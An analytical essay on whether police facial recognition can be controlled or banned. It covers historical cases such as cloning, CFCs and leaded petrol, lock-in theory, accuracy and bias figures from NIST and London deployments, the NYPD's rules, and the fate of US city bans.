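Societies restrained human reproductive cloning before it was used. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell, the only lamb from 277 attempts. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature the next year, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method. There is no longer a technical barrier, but nobody is known to have produced a cloned child.

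Human cloning comes closer to the early questioning that Leslie preferred than to retrospective anticipation. Few people wanted it, the risk of miscarriage and deformity put scientists off, and no industry depended on it. It is also harder to do in secret, because it requires a clinic and a pregnancy and, if it succeeds, produces a child. A police officer can run a face search in seconds, and often only the police have a record of it. Restraint on cloning is therefore weak evidence of whether a society can withdraw a cheap tool that powerful agencies already find useful.

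Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a better test because they were profitable and used worldwide. After scientists found that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and production almost ceased, although chemists still know how to make them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Despite this serious breach, the reversal has lasted well over the ten years that seem a fair test.

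Facial recognition is again harder to withdraw than CFCs were. A limited number of factories made CFCs, air samples could expose cheating, and manufacturers had substitutes that kept refrigerators cold. Those substitutes satisfied ozone scientists, but the kind of substitute Ellul's theory predicts for face scanning would not satisfy an opponent of mass surveillance.

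## The view that use entrenches itself, so early limits matter most

CFCs had been on sale for more than fifty years when governments agreed to phase them out, and poorer countries did not finish until 2010. If anyone had known in 1931 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, a ban would have taken a new product from a few manufacturers. People who think that use entrenches itself agree with the social shaping school that societies can refuse a technology, and with Dafoe that the pressure to keep it is real. They add that refusal gets harder with each year of use, so early limits do the most good.

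### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time smog and traffic jams arrived, whole towns depended on driving.

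Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough, but he did not conclude that control was impossible. He advised governments to prefer technologies where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. By that standard, a police trial of facial recognition with an end date is better than a ten-year contract.

Leaded petrol is an example of late control. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s, when American companies began selling it. The United States started to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

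Facial recognition fits only half of the dilemma well, because its critics foresaw some of the harm. Civil liberties groups warned Detroit about false matches two years before the police arrested Michael Oliver, but officials went ahead. Officials hear many warnings, though, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that people have reflexively called for new statutes and agencies over every invention from the printing press to generative AI. If most early alarms are false, acting on all of them would also do harm.

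### Momentum and lock-in

Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power, used the term "technological momentum" for the way technological systems become harder to change as they grow. He argued that society has the most influence on a system while it is young, and that a large, mature system does more to shape society because many people's jobs, skills and investments depend on it.

One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical company BASF. It had built plants and trained engineers to make ammonia at very high pressure, and after the First World War it looked for other uses for both, first in making methanol and then in making petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

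Hughes thought that momentum could be overcome by pressure on many parts of a system at once. In the 1970s, higher oil prices, foreign competition and pollution laws together pushed American carmakers towards smaller and cleaner cars. Police facial recognition also has many parts, including custody photographs, cameras, contracts and trained operators. A ban on the software leaves the others in place, so police could readily resume using it if the council changed its mind.

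Economists have described a related process called lock-in, in which past adoption makes leaving a technology too costly, even if nobody would choose it afresh. W. Brian Arthur modelled it in 1989 with two competing technologies, A and B, whose buyers arrive in random order. Each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, a property called increasing returns. Suppose a buyer prefers B by an amount p, and each existing user adds s to a technology's value. That buyer will still choose A once

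n_A − n_B > p / s,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of existing users. If p is 6 and s is 2, A needs a lead of more than three users. After that even people who prefer B choose A, so the lead only grows. Arthur showed that chance arrivals eventually produce such a lead. Nobody can tell beforehand which technology will get it, and it may be the worse one.

Paul David's 1985 example of lock-in was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout, and retraining was expensive. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak, and that Dvorak had been involved in some of the tests. If they are right, QWERTY may have lasted because nothing much better was available. Similarly, a police force still using face searches after ten years may be locked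 in, or may simply find them useful.

Increasing returns also vary across the uses of facial recognition. Unlocking a phone with your face does not become more useful when your neighbour does it too. Shops that pool their watchlists gain from each new member, and so do police forces that pool their photographs. Clearview's customers depend on one another much less, because the company copied its pictures from the web, and a police department can search them all even if no other department joins.

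### An illustration with a shared network

A small invented example shows how the timing and size of a ban interact. Suppose police agencies can join a network and search one another's photographs. Joining costs 10, and each other member's photographs are worth 2, so an agency that shares with n others gains

G(n) = 2n − 10.

An agency gains from joining only when n, the number of other members, is more than 5. At exactly 5 it breaks even. Suppose that a member that breaks even stays, and that a ban forces three members out.

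| Members before the ban | Gain to each | Gain to each remaining member after three leave | Fewest removals that make the network unravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −6 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 28 | 22 | 15 |

In the network of six, the three remaining agencies each share with only two others. Each loses 6 and leaves, so the network collapses although the ban covered only half of it. In the network of twenty, the remaining seventeen each still gain 22 and stay. A ban causes a network of N members to collapse only if it removes at least N − 5 of them.

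A late ban can therefore work, but it has to cover many agencies. A few towns could end the network of six, but ending the network of twenty would take a state or national law. If one town leaves the larger network, it protects its residents from searches by its own police, but the other nineteen agencies lose only 2 each.

Agencies also have more to lose as the network grows. A member loses nothing by leaving the six-agency network but loses 28 by leaving the twenty-agency network, which gives the member's chief more reason to lobby against a ban.

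The network is weakest at the start. The first agency to join has nobody to share with and loses 10, the next loses 8, and the first five lose 30 between them on joining. Somebody has to cover those losses, such as a vendor offering free trials (as Clearview did) or a government paying grants. A legislature could stop the network without a ban by cutting off the money.

Costs that an agency can't recover change the result. Suppose 6 of the 10 went on installation and training, and only 4 is a running cost. An existing member then stays as long as 2n is at least 4, so two other members are enough. The network of six now survives the loss of three members, but not four. This is a small example of lock-in, since the three remaining agencies stay in a network that none of them would join afresh.

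The example treats all agencies as equal, but real agencies are not. If one member holds a whole state's driving-licence photographs, removing it could matter more than removing ten small towns. The example also leaves out the people whose faces are in the database. It shows when agencies would find a network worth keeping, but it doesn't address whether they should have one.

### Small intrusions and the case for a ban

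Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), think facial recognition becomes entrenched in people's expectations as well as in budgets. They start from obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or interpret. Strangers on a train could always see your face but could not learn your name from it. Because this protection came from the limits of human memory and the lack of a machine that could do better, rather than from any law, legislators hardly noticed that they were relying on it. In 2026 Hartzog and Selinger argued for a legal right to obscurity, tied to human dignity (RIT, 2026).

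With Johanna Gunawan, they divide losses of privacy into "nicks" and "chops". A nick is a use of technology that exposes people a little more but carries a low risk of immediate harm, while a chop carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. They tell the two apart by asking how much cheaper the technology makes surveillance, how far it departs from what people are used to, how much power it gives the watchers and how many people it affects.

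Clearview counts as a chop on all four. Apple's Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone, barely counted as an intrusion when it appeared in 2017. The phone stores the encrypted faceprint, so Apple builds no database for anyone to search. Hartzog and colleagues still treat the spread of Face ID as a source of nicks, because it gets people used to having their faces scanned every day. They also cite summer camps that use facial recognition to pick out children in photographs for their parents. Parents already expect the staff to watch the children, so little changes at first. But a parent who has accepted facial recognition at camp may find it harder to object when a school proposes it.

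On this view, wider use may also weaken legal protection in the United States. To decide whether the police have carried out a search that the Constitution restricts, courts usually ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, so people who come to expect less privacy may receive less protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against police who had pointed a heat detector at a house without a warrant, partly because the device was not in general public use. Justice Stevens, in dissent, called this criterion perverse because it would remove the protection just as the equipment became common and the threat to privacy grew.

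Small uses lower people's expectations, which makes a larger intrusion easier to accept. The larger intrusion then becomes the starting point for more small ones. Hartzog and Selinger think consent forms and warrants can't break this loop, because each one makes the practice more ordinary. They reject even an exception for emergencies, which they expect to become routine. Hartzog, Selinger and Judy Hyojoo Rhee (2025), in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, called the result "a perfect storm that only prohibition can stop". Their opponents answer that rules can allow the useful searches and forbid the rest.

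### How well the slope argument holds up

Slippery slope arguments have a bad reputation, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that they must justify making one. By their own standard, they must identify the mechanism that leads people from each step to the next and explain why nobody will stop it in time.

Hartzog and colleagues have good evidence that easier identification leads to more of it. British forces now run far more retrospective searches each month than officers could do by leafing through custody photographs. Hartzog and colleagues also borrow a mechanism from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. Suppose a town installs ordinary cameras under strict rules, with the support of residents who would have refused face scanning. Years later the upgrade to facial recognition costs almost nothing, and opponents can no longer object to the expense. This is a causal claim, but it covers only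 residents who objected to the price, since those who objected to being identified still have the same reason to object.

There is also evidence that police use a system for more purposes once they have it. Detroit's police had said they would use facial recognition only for violent crime, but they falsely arrested Oliver and Williams over thefts. We can't tell from one city how often this happens, but the example shows that an official assurance may not last.

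The claim that people come to accept surveillance by living with it has less support. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this effect exists, how common it is and how far it carries over from one setting to another, and that the right studies would have to follow people for years. They rely instead on more general psychology, such as the finding that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. They argue that lawmakers who wait for the long studies will act too late, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma.

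The timing of events gives this view mixed support. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, two years after Apple introduced Face ID, so people who were getting used to one kind of face scanning could still refuse another. But two years may be too short a test. Smart glasses fit the view better. Google Glass met a public backlash in 2013, while Meta's later camera glasses sold well and drew less alarm. However, Google Glass cost $1,500 and made its wearers conspicuous, so price and looks may explain much of the difference.

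The legal step is well documented for constitutional cases in the United States, but it does not extend to every kind of law. A city ordinance that forbids police face searches stays in force until the council repeals it, even if residents stop minding the searches. This favours a written ban over a standard that rests on expectations, but it equally favours any other explicit rule, such as a statute that lists the crimes for which police may search. The argument therefore supports clear limits better than it supports the claim that only a total ban will work.

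That last claim is a prediction, and so is the claim that current American law makes mass surveillance "nearly inevitable". Predictions that depend on several steps are less likely to come true than they sound. If there are four steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For the whole sequence to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 97% likely.

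Hartzog and Selinger could reply that supporters of surveillance can keep trying. Suppose a town that has refused facial recognition has an 8% chance each year of giving in. This figure is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. Over ten years, the chance that the town gives in at least once is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The reply works only if giving in is harder to undo than refusing, because otherwise the town could refuse again. Their forecast therefore depends on lock-in as much as on psychology.

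### Would Ryan Calo agree?

In the spring of 2026 Hartzog and Selinger described their position as a soft form of determinism and denied that technology is an unstoppable force. They argued that human nature, incentives and what they called the invitingness of affordances make some outcomes more likely. An affordance is something a tool makes possible or easy, as a handle makes it easy to pull a door. A system that names anyone in a photograph within seconds invites people to use it whenever they are curious.

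They then asked whether Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, would agree with either the prediction or the ban. Calo was a natural choice because his book *Law and Technology* (2025) attacks the belief that technology is inevitable. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he uses the term "technological fog" for recurring misconceptions that make technology appear inevitable, obscure human agency and frustrate regulation. According to The Living Library's *Law and Technology*, Calo's book treats law as uniquely placed to guide and constrain technology so that people can flourish.

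On this evidence Calo also rejects fatalism, but might distrust a forecast that surveillance is nearly inevitable, since such forecasts can add to the confusion. According to the University of Washington's *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), Calo thinks a single discipline can resolve few interesting questions about technology. That would be a reason, before basing a law on normalisation, to ask psychologists whether it happens.

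Calo's position does not rule out a ban. His book opens with the Amish and other groups that deliberately decide which technologies to accept, according to the interviewer in Tech Policy Press' *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. Many Amish communities forbid members to own cars but let them accept rides, and this rule has held for about a century. They could strictly prohibit one use without predicting that every car ride leads to ownership. But the rule depends on a close-knit community that can enforce it, which a city can't easily copy.

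Calo does not appear to have replied in print, but the three scholars talk to one another. Hartzog thanked Calo and Selinger for comments on an earlier essay, and Boston University School of Law's *Law and Technology* (2025) announced a public conversation about the book between Calo, Hartzog and two colleagues in September of that year.

### Pessimism without fatalism

The earlier essay, *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (Hartzog, 2024), predicts that companies will take all the personal data they can and that people will get used to it. The prediction is pessimistic but not fatalist, because the essay calls these dynamics "inevitable unless lawmakers intervene". It also lists a "begrudging and fatalistic acceptance" among the likely effects of surveillance, which makes fatalism part of the problem. Hartzog has testified to Congress several times and served on a Massachusetts commission on facial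 recognition, according to Boston University School of Law's profile *Woodrow Hartzog*, which also suggests that he is not a fatalist.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the law professor Jon Penney reach a similar conclusion but make a more modest claim for bans. They warned that AI-powered surveillance could suffocate democratic life, and wrote in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) that bans on facial recognition "can slow development", alongside privacy laws and measures to break up alliances between governments and technology companies. If use entrenches itself, such a delay is worth having because it leaves more time to act while the technology is still easy to control.

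If incentives and habit are as strong as Hartzog and Selinger say, they should also make it hard for legislators to pass a total ban and keep it. Hartzog and Selinger's best reply is that a ban can entrench itself too. A police force that never buys the system trains no operators and signs no contracts, so it has less to lose by continuing without it. This again favours acting early. It may already be late for police searches of existing databases, and small local bans may change little outside their own borders.

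Facial recognition in ordinary glasses is a newer use. In February 2026 the columnist Dave Lee, citing a *New York Times* report, described Meta's internal discussions about adding it to its popular smart glasses, possibly within the year. Lee (2026), in *Meta Is Wrong to Try to Sneak Into Privacy Intrusion*, quoted the company's expectation of launching "during a dynamic political environment", and took this to mean Meta hoped its critics would be too distracted to object. The plan would test the forecast, since buyers who once mocked a camera on someone's face would have to accept one that can name strangers. To prevent this easily, legislators would have to act before such glasses were common, while most of the harm was still a prediction.

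## The view that control means rules for use, not removal

Many police leaders and policy researchers, and some legal scholars, believe societies can control facial recognition but that a ban is the wrong way to do it. They think a society controls a technology by deciding who may use it, on whom and with what checks, as it controls cars with driving licences and speed limits. If they are right, police could keep the searches that find violent offenders without scanning every street. Hartzog and Selinger, by contrast, want a total ban because they expect every permitted use to grow into a larger one.

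### The case for rules

Olivia Shen argued in *Getting the Balance Right with Facial Recognition*, a 2020 commentary from the Washington policy institute CSIS, that wholesale bans are counterproductive because they could stifle public debate and hide the real cause of many problems, which is often human error or poor policy. In one example, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare 120 pictures of California lawmakers with police mugshots and got 26 false matches. The testers had left the match threshold at the default of 80%, although Amazon recommended 99% for police work. Shen conceded that police departments might not be using the higher setting either. The example supports Shen's point that settings matter, but it also shows that a vendor's advice cannot replace an enforced rule.

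Anne Bowser's *Beyond Bans*, a paper for the Wilson Center in Washington, argued that bias runs through the whole of criminal justice, so action on facial recognition alone would not deal with it. In 2016, Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown Law's privacy centre drafted a model statute that would have let police search mugshots when they reasonably suspected someone of a crime, but required a court order to search driving-licence photographs.

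British supporters of rules for facial recognition also tend to want police to use it more. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) described a study by the consultancy Leapwise that argued for "coordinated national expansion". The study recommended mandatory training, automatic deletion of the faces of people police are not looking for, and a single legal framework. Its evidence was that live systems had become much more accurate. At the Notting Hill Carnival, 1 of 96 alerts was correct in 2017, compared with 96 of 98 in 2025. Across England and Wales, police recorded 28 false alerts and 1,408 true ones in 2024, then 13 false and 1,898 true in 2025 up to late September.

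### What the accuracy tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent tests on algorithms that developers submit. It counts the same two kinds of error as the National Physical Laboratory did, missed people and wrong matches.

The best systems make very few errors in NIST's tests. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a 0.15% miss rate for NEC, which makes the Metropolitan Police's live system. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier to the New York police, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including a search of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in matching border photographs to visa pictures by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

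These results are for the newest software, which police may not be using. In slides from 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST reported broad and lasting gains in accuracy but listed the use of old algorithms as a risk. Britain's Home Office, for example, was using an outdated version of Cognitec's software, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. That helps explain how police searches of custody photographs could show large racial gaps years after the leading algorithms had improved.

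Newer tests still show these gaps, though. NIST's 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that most made more errors on Asian and African American faces than on white ones, and more on women than on men. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives newer examples from searches of a database of about 350,000 people. In one, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as searches for East European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

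NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, these group sizes would account for a factor of about 3.4 in the East Asian figure, leaving a gap of about 60 times. The same adjustment would widen the West African gap from 19 times to about 50.

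New York's police may use only algorithms that NIST has tested. This rule is weak because NIST measures how algorithms perform but does not pass or fail them. A rule that set a maximum error rate for every demographic group would exclude more algorithms.

### The Croydon pilot

The Metropolitan Police's best-documented example is a pilot in Croydon, south London, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The force fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of the high street, instead of parking a camera van, and switched them on only when officers were there to respond to alerts. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in 24 operations, and officers made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people counted, though the count may include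 regular shoppers many times. Those arrested included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment, gives fuller figures for the second half of the pilot. In the 12 Croydon deployments from January to March, the cameras scanned about 262,000 faces and produced 161 alerts. One alert was confirmed as false, the only one in the whole pilot by the force's count. Officers made 89 arrests and took no action after 57 alerts, about a third of the total.

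The software had correctly recognised most of those 57 people. Watchlists include people police want to arrest and people they want to check, such as sex offenders under court orders. At the 2025 carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A true alert means that the software recognised someone, who may have been obeying the law.

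The same annual review covered all of London in the year to September 2025. Officers made 962 arrests, and the system falsely flagged ten people among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. The system produced 2,077 alerts, so about one in 208 was false. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten were Black. Ten cases are few, but the result is hard to explain by chance. If 23% of the people scanned had been Black, roughly Croydon's share, and everyone had run the same risk, eight or more of the ten would be Black about once in 5,000 times. Even if half of those scanned had been Black, it would happen about once in 18 times. The force says independent tests show consistent performance across groups.

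### Why a low error rate can still mean many wrong stops

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on both the software and how many wanted people walk past. The table below assumes that 100,000 people pass a camera and that the camera recognises everyone on the watchlist. It compares the Metropolitan Police's recent record of about one false alert per 250,000 faces with the Home Office's worst case of one per 6,000.

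| People on the watchlist among 100,000 passers-by | Share of alerts that are wrong, at 1 in 250,000 | Share of alerts that are wrong, at 1 in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 (the Croydon rate) | 0.7% | 21% |
| 10 | 4% | 63% |
| 1 | 29% | 94% |

Croydon does well partly because many people on the watchlist shop there. Other places have far fewer. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists more than 10,800 faces and no alerts in the town of Sale on two days in October 2025. The Manchester watchlists were also much shorter, at about 2,900 people against 17,000 or more in London. If police extend the cameras from the busiest crime spots to ordinary high streets, a larger share of the people they stop will be innocent, even if the software doesn't get worse.

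Wrong stops also increase with the number of faces scanned. If British police scanned 100 million faces a year, one false alert per 250,000 faces would mean 400 false alerts, and one per 6,000 would mean nearly 17,000. Most would end in a short conversation, but some would not. In February 2024, after a false alert, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents.

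### Did the cameras reduce crime?

The Metropolitan Police said that crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the Croydon pilot, compared with the same six months a year earlier. Nobody can tell from that figure whether the cameras reduced crime, because the force did not report how crime changed in a similar area without them. Crime may have been falling across London. Police chose Croydon because it was a hotspot, and crime often falls without intervention in places chosen when it is unusually high.

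The comparison has two further problems. Camera vans had been visiting Croydon for two years before the pilot, so the earlier period also included facial recognition. The pilot's cameras also scanned for only about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. Arresting a few prolific offenders in that time could still have reduced crime, but the extra officers on the street might have done the same without cameras.

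The arrests are better evidence, since officers found people who had evaded other methods for months or years. But the rate of one arrest every 35 minutes is based on how long the cameras ran, not on how many hours officers worked. If 20 officers attended each operation, an arrest took nearly 12 hours of police time. A fair test would compare similar teams working the same hours from the same watchlist, some with the cameras and some without.

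At least one controlled study exists, though it covers American police, who mostly search photographs after a crime. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, writing in *Cities* in 2024, compared changes in violence in cities whose police had adopted facial recognition with changes in cities whose police had not. Homicide and serious violence fell further in the cities that had adopted it, and racial gaps in arrests for violence did not widen. An earlier study by Johnson and others had found wider gaps between Black and white arrest rates in places that used the technology. Neither study assigned the software at random, and a city that buys it may be improving its policing in other ways at the same time. These studies are the best reason to think the benefit might be real, but they can't show how much of it London's cameras would produce.

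The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* reports criticism by Karen Yeung and her colleague Li of London's ten trials between 2016 and 2019. They found that the trials concentrated on catching wanted people and paid too little attention to harm. They also objected to calling these deployments trials because they led to real arrests.

### New York's rules

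The NYPD's February 2026 policy, *Facial Recognition*, is a good example of the rules that supporters have in mind. It bans live scanning and limits searches to six purposes, including identifying crime suspects, missing persons and the dead. A detective with a picture of an unknown face must submit it with a case number to a specialist unit. The unit's software compares it with arrest and parole photographs and returns a pool of candidates.

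A trained investigator then compares each candidate's features with the picture, colleagues review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. The detective receives a report stating that the match is not grounds for an arrest or a search warrant. The detective needs other evidence to arrest anyone.

This last safeguard is weaker than it looks because the other evidence may not be independent. Facial recognition software is designed to find the person who looks most like the suspect. If police then show a witness that person's photograph, the witness may pick it out because of the same resemblance. Something similar happened before the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, and the city later agreed in a settlement to restrict such line-ups. A phone record or a fingerprint would be a better check because neither depends on what the suspect looks like.

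As an exception to the policy, three senior officials can together approve a search of photographs from outside the police collection in a particular case. They also decide whether uses the policy did not foresee are appropriate. The department does not seek a court's approval before it searches. Its supervisors and Internal Affairs Bureau investigate misuse, but a city law also provides for audits by an inspector general.

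### Do the rules bind?

Supporters and prohibitionists disagree most about what happens after police adopt such rules. Supporters expect the rules to restrain police, while prohibitionists expect police to break them or later loosen them, and meanwhile to use them to reassure the public as the cameras spread.

Some rules do constrain the police. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, has called live facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching", and DNA is a good precedent for supporters of this view. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 against keeping innocent people's profiles indefinitely, Britain passed a law and deleted more than 1.7 million of them, while police went on using DNA. Every London deployment of live facial recognition in the 2026 log used the same match threshold, 0.64, so officers at least did not lower that setting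 to get more alerts.

Other evidence supports the case for a ban. Within weeks, police chiefs dropped their stricter threshold for custody-photograph searches. Detroit's police had said they would use facial recognition only for violent crime, but they used it more widely. Officers in New Orleans broke a city ordinance. Garvie, who had helped draft the Georgetown model statute, called for a moratorium in 2019 after finding that Detroit and Chicago had bought systems capable of live scanning.

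A police force can also follow the wording of a rule while doing little to limit its watchlists. The Metropolitan Police calls its watchlists "bespoke" and says officers create each one no more than 24 hours before a deployment. But on 6 January 2026 the list for Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 entries, and the list for Harrow, on the other side of the city, had 16,834. Because the lists were so close in size, they probably contained nearly the same people, drawn from those wanted across London. By mid-October the lists had grown to about 18,500 entries.

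The force's plans also changed quickly. In January 2026 it had "no plans to extend the pilot to other areas", according to the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*. In June, two months after it won in the High Court, it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by December and a faster rollout across London from 2027. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026) cites the court's approval of the force's safeguards in support of the plan. The January statement was not a promise, but the expansion fits the prohibitionists' prediction that good rules make expansion easier. Supporters can reply that a technology which has passed its legal tests and found wanted people ought to expand.

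Whether rules for use amount to control probably depends on who can change them. Police can relax a policy they wrote themselves as soon as it gets in their way, but changing a statute takes a vote in Parliament. In *Notting Hill Carnival* (2025), the British campaign group Big Brother Watch's main complaint was that the Metropolitan Police was writing its own rules. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that in June 2026 civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch, urged the force to halt the cameras until Parliament had legislated. Someone who believes in regulated use could accept that demand, because the groups were asking for rules before expansion, not a permanent ban.

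## Whether city and state bans have lasted

Starting in 2019, several American cities banned their police from using facial recognition at all, which goes further than the rules British campaigners want. Ten years seems a fair test of a ban, and the oldest of these is seven and a half years old, but that period includes a sharp rise in murders and two presidential elections. Some of the bans did not last.

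San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer, and Boston and the Portlands in Oregon and Maine did so in 2020. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, with five more added in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. But Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 partial or total city and county bans in May 2022, six fewer than those figures add up to. Repeals are unlikely to explain the gap, because New Orleans had not yet reversed its ban. The two articles probably differ on how much a law must forbid to count as a ban.

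### San Francisco's ban and its exemptions

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the city's facial recognition ban by eight votes to one, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The San Francisco Administrative Code bars city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using facial recognition on city-issued software or devices, or information obtained from the technology.

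The phrase "city-issued" is open to dispute, since a search on another agency's computer doesn't obviously use city software. But the code excuses a department that accidentally receives a match only if it didn't ask for the match and logs it in an annual report, which suggests that departments aren't allowed to ask for matches.

A department may own a phone with built-in face unlocking if it needs the phone for other reasons and can't delete the feature, but its staff may not use the feature. The airport and the port are exempt. The district attorney and the sheriff can certify in writing that they need a surveillance tool for an investigation, which may let them avoid the ban. The ban doesn't apply to companies or private individuals.

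Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who sponsored San Francisco's ban, expected the city to amend it, according to Fortune (2019). The supervisors did so that December, but voters made a larger change to the surrounding law in March 2024 by passing Proposition E with 60% of the vote, according to Wired's *5 Years After San Francisco Banned Face Recognition* (2024). Police previously needed the supervisors' approval before using a new surveillance tool. Now they can use one for a year before submitting a policy for it, and can keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote to reject the policy.

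The police have already used this freedom. In October 2024 they began a trial of tracking devices that officers fire at fleeing cars. The supervisors did not approve a policy for the devices until April 2026, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices*. They were voting on a tool already in use, which is the situation Collingridge warned about.

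Proposition E did not repeal the ban on facial recognition, and a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Wired that the ban still stood, but the measure made the ban's reach less certain. *Proposition E* (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2024) exempts police drones and public safety cameras from the chapter of the code that contains the ban, and it overrides conflicting ordinances. A police lawyer could therefore argue that facial recognition built into a drone is legal. An opponent could answer that the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of its chapter, and that Proposition E makes police technology subject to the city's privacy policies.

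Critics think San Francisco's ban has lost most of its force. Brian Hofer, who runs the campaign group Secure Justice, told 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) that the group was suing the city for violating the ban. The lawsuit presupposes that the ban is still law.

### Portland's ban on businesses

Portland, Oregon, went further than San Francisco. According to the City of Portland, its council unanimously passed two ordinances in September 2020. One immediately banned city bureaus from buying or using facial recognition. The other banned private businesses from using it in "places of public accommodation" from January 2021. These are, roughly, premises open to the public, such as shops, hotels and restaurants.

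The City of Portland's *34.10.040 Exceptions* lets a business use facial recognition where another law requires it, and lets people unlock their own phones and computers with their faces. The ordinance therefore treats verification on a personal device differently from scanning customers, a distinction San Francisco's first ban did not make.

Anyone injured by a material violation of Portland's ban on facial recognition by businesses can sue the business for $1,000 for each day the violation lasts, plus lawyers' fees, according to JD Supra's *Portland's New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty*. At that rate, a shop that broke the rule for a month could owe a single customer about $30,000. The first lawsuit came about two years after the ban took effect, according to Stein's *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires*.

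Portland's ordinance passed even though Amazon spent $24,000 lobbying against it, and the Oregon Bankers Association was refused an exemption for banks, according to ITPro's *Portland, Ore. passes a law banning facial-recognition technology*. The ban on business use was still in the city code in November 2026.

### Which bans survive

The table marks a ban as in force only where evidence from 2026 shows that it is. A ban marked "unconfirmed" lacks such evidence and should not count as either a survival or a failure.

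| Place | Adopted | What it restricted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | City departments | In force, amended; lawsuit alleges violations |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 2019 | City departments | Unconfirmed |
| Oakland, California | July 2019 | City departments | Unconfirmed |
| California | October 2019 | Police body cameras | Expired at the end of 2022 |
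| Boston | June 2020 | City departments | Unconfirmed |
| Jackson, Mississippi | August 2020 | Police | Unconfirmed |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City bureaus and private businesses | Business ban in force; bureau ban unconfirmed |
| Vermont | 2020 | Nearly all police use | Weakened in 2021; unconfirmed since |
| Portland, Maine | 2020 | City departments | Unconfirmed |
| Madison, Wisconsin | December 2020 | City departments | Unconfirmed |
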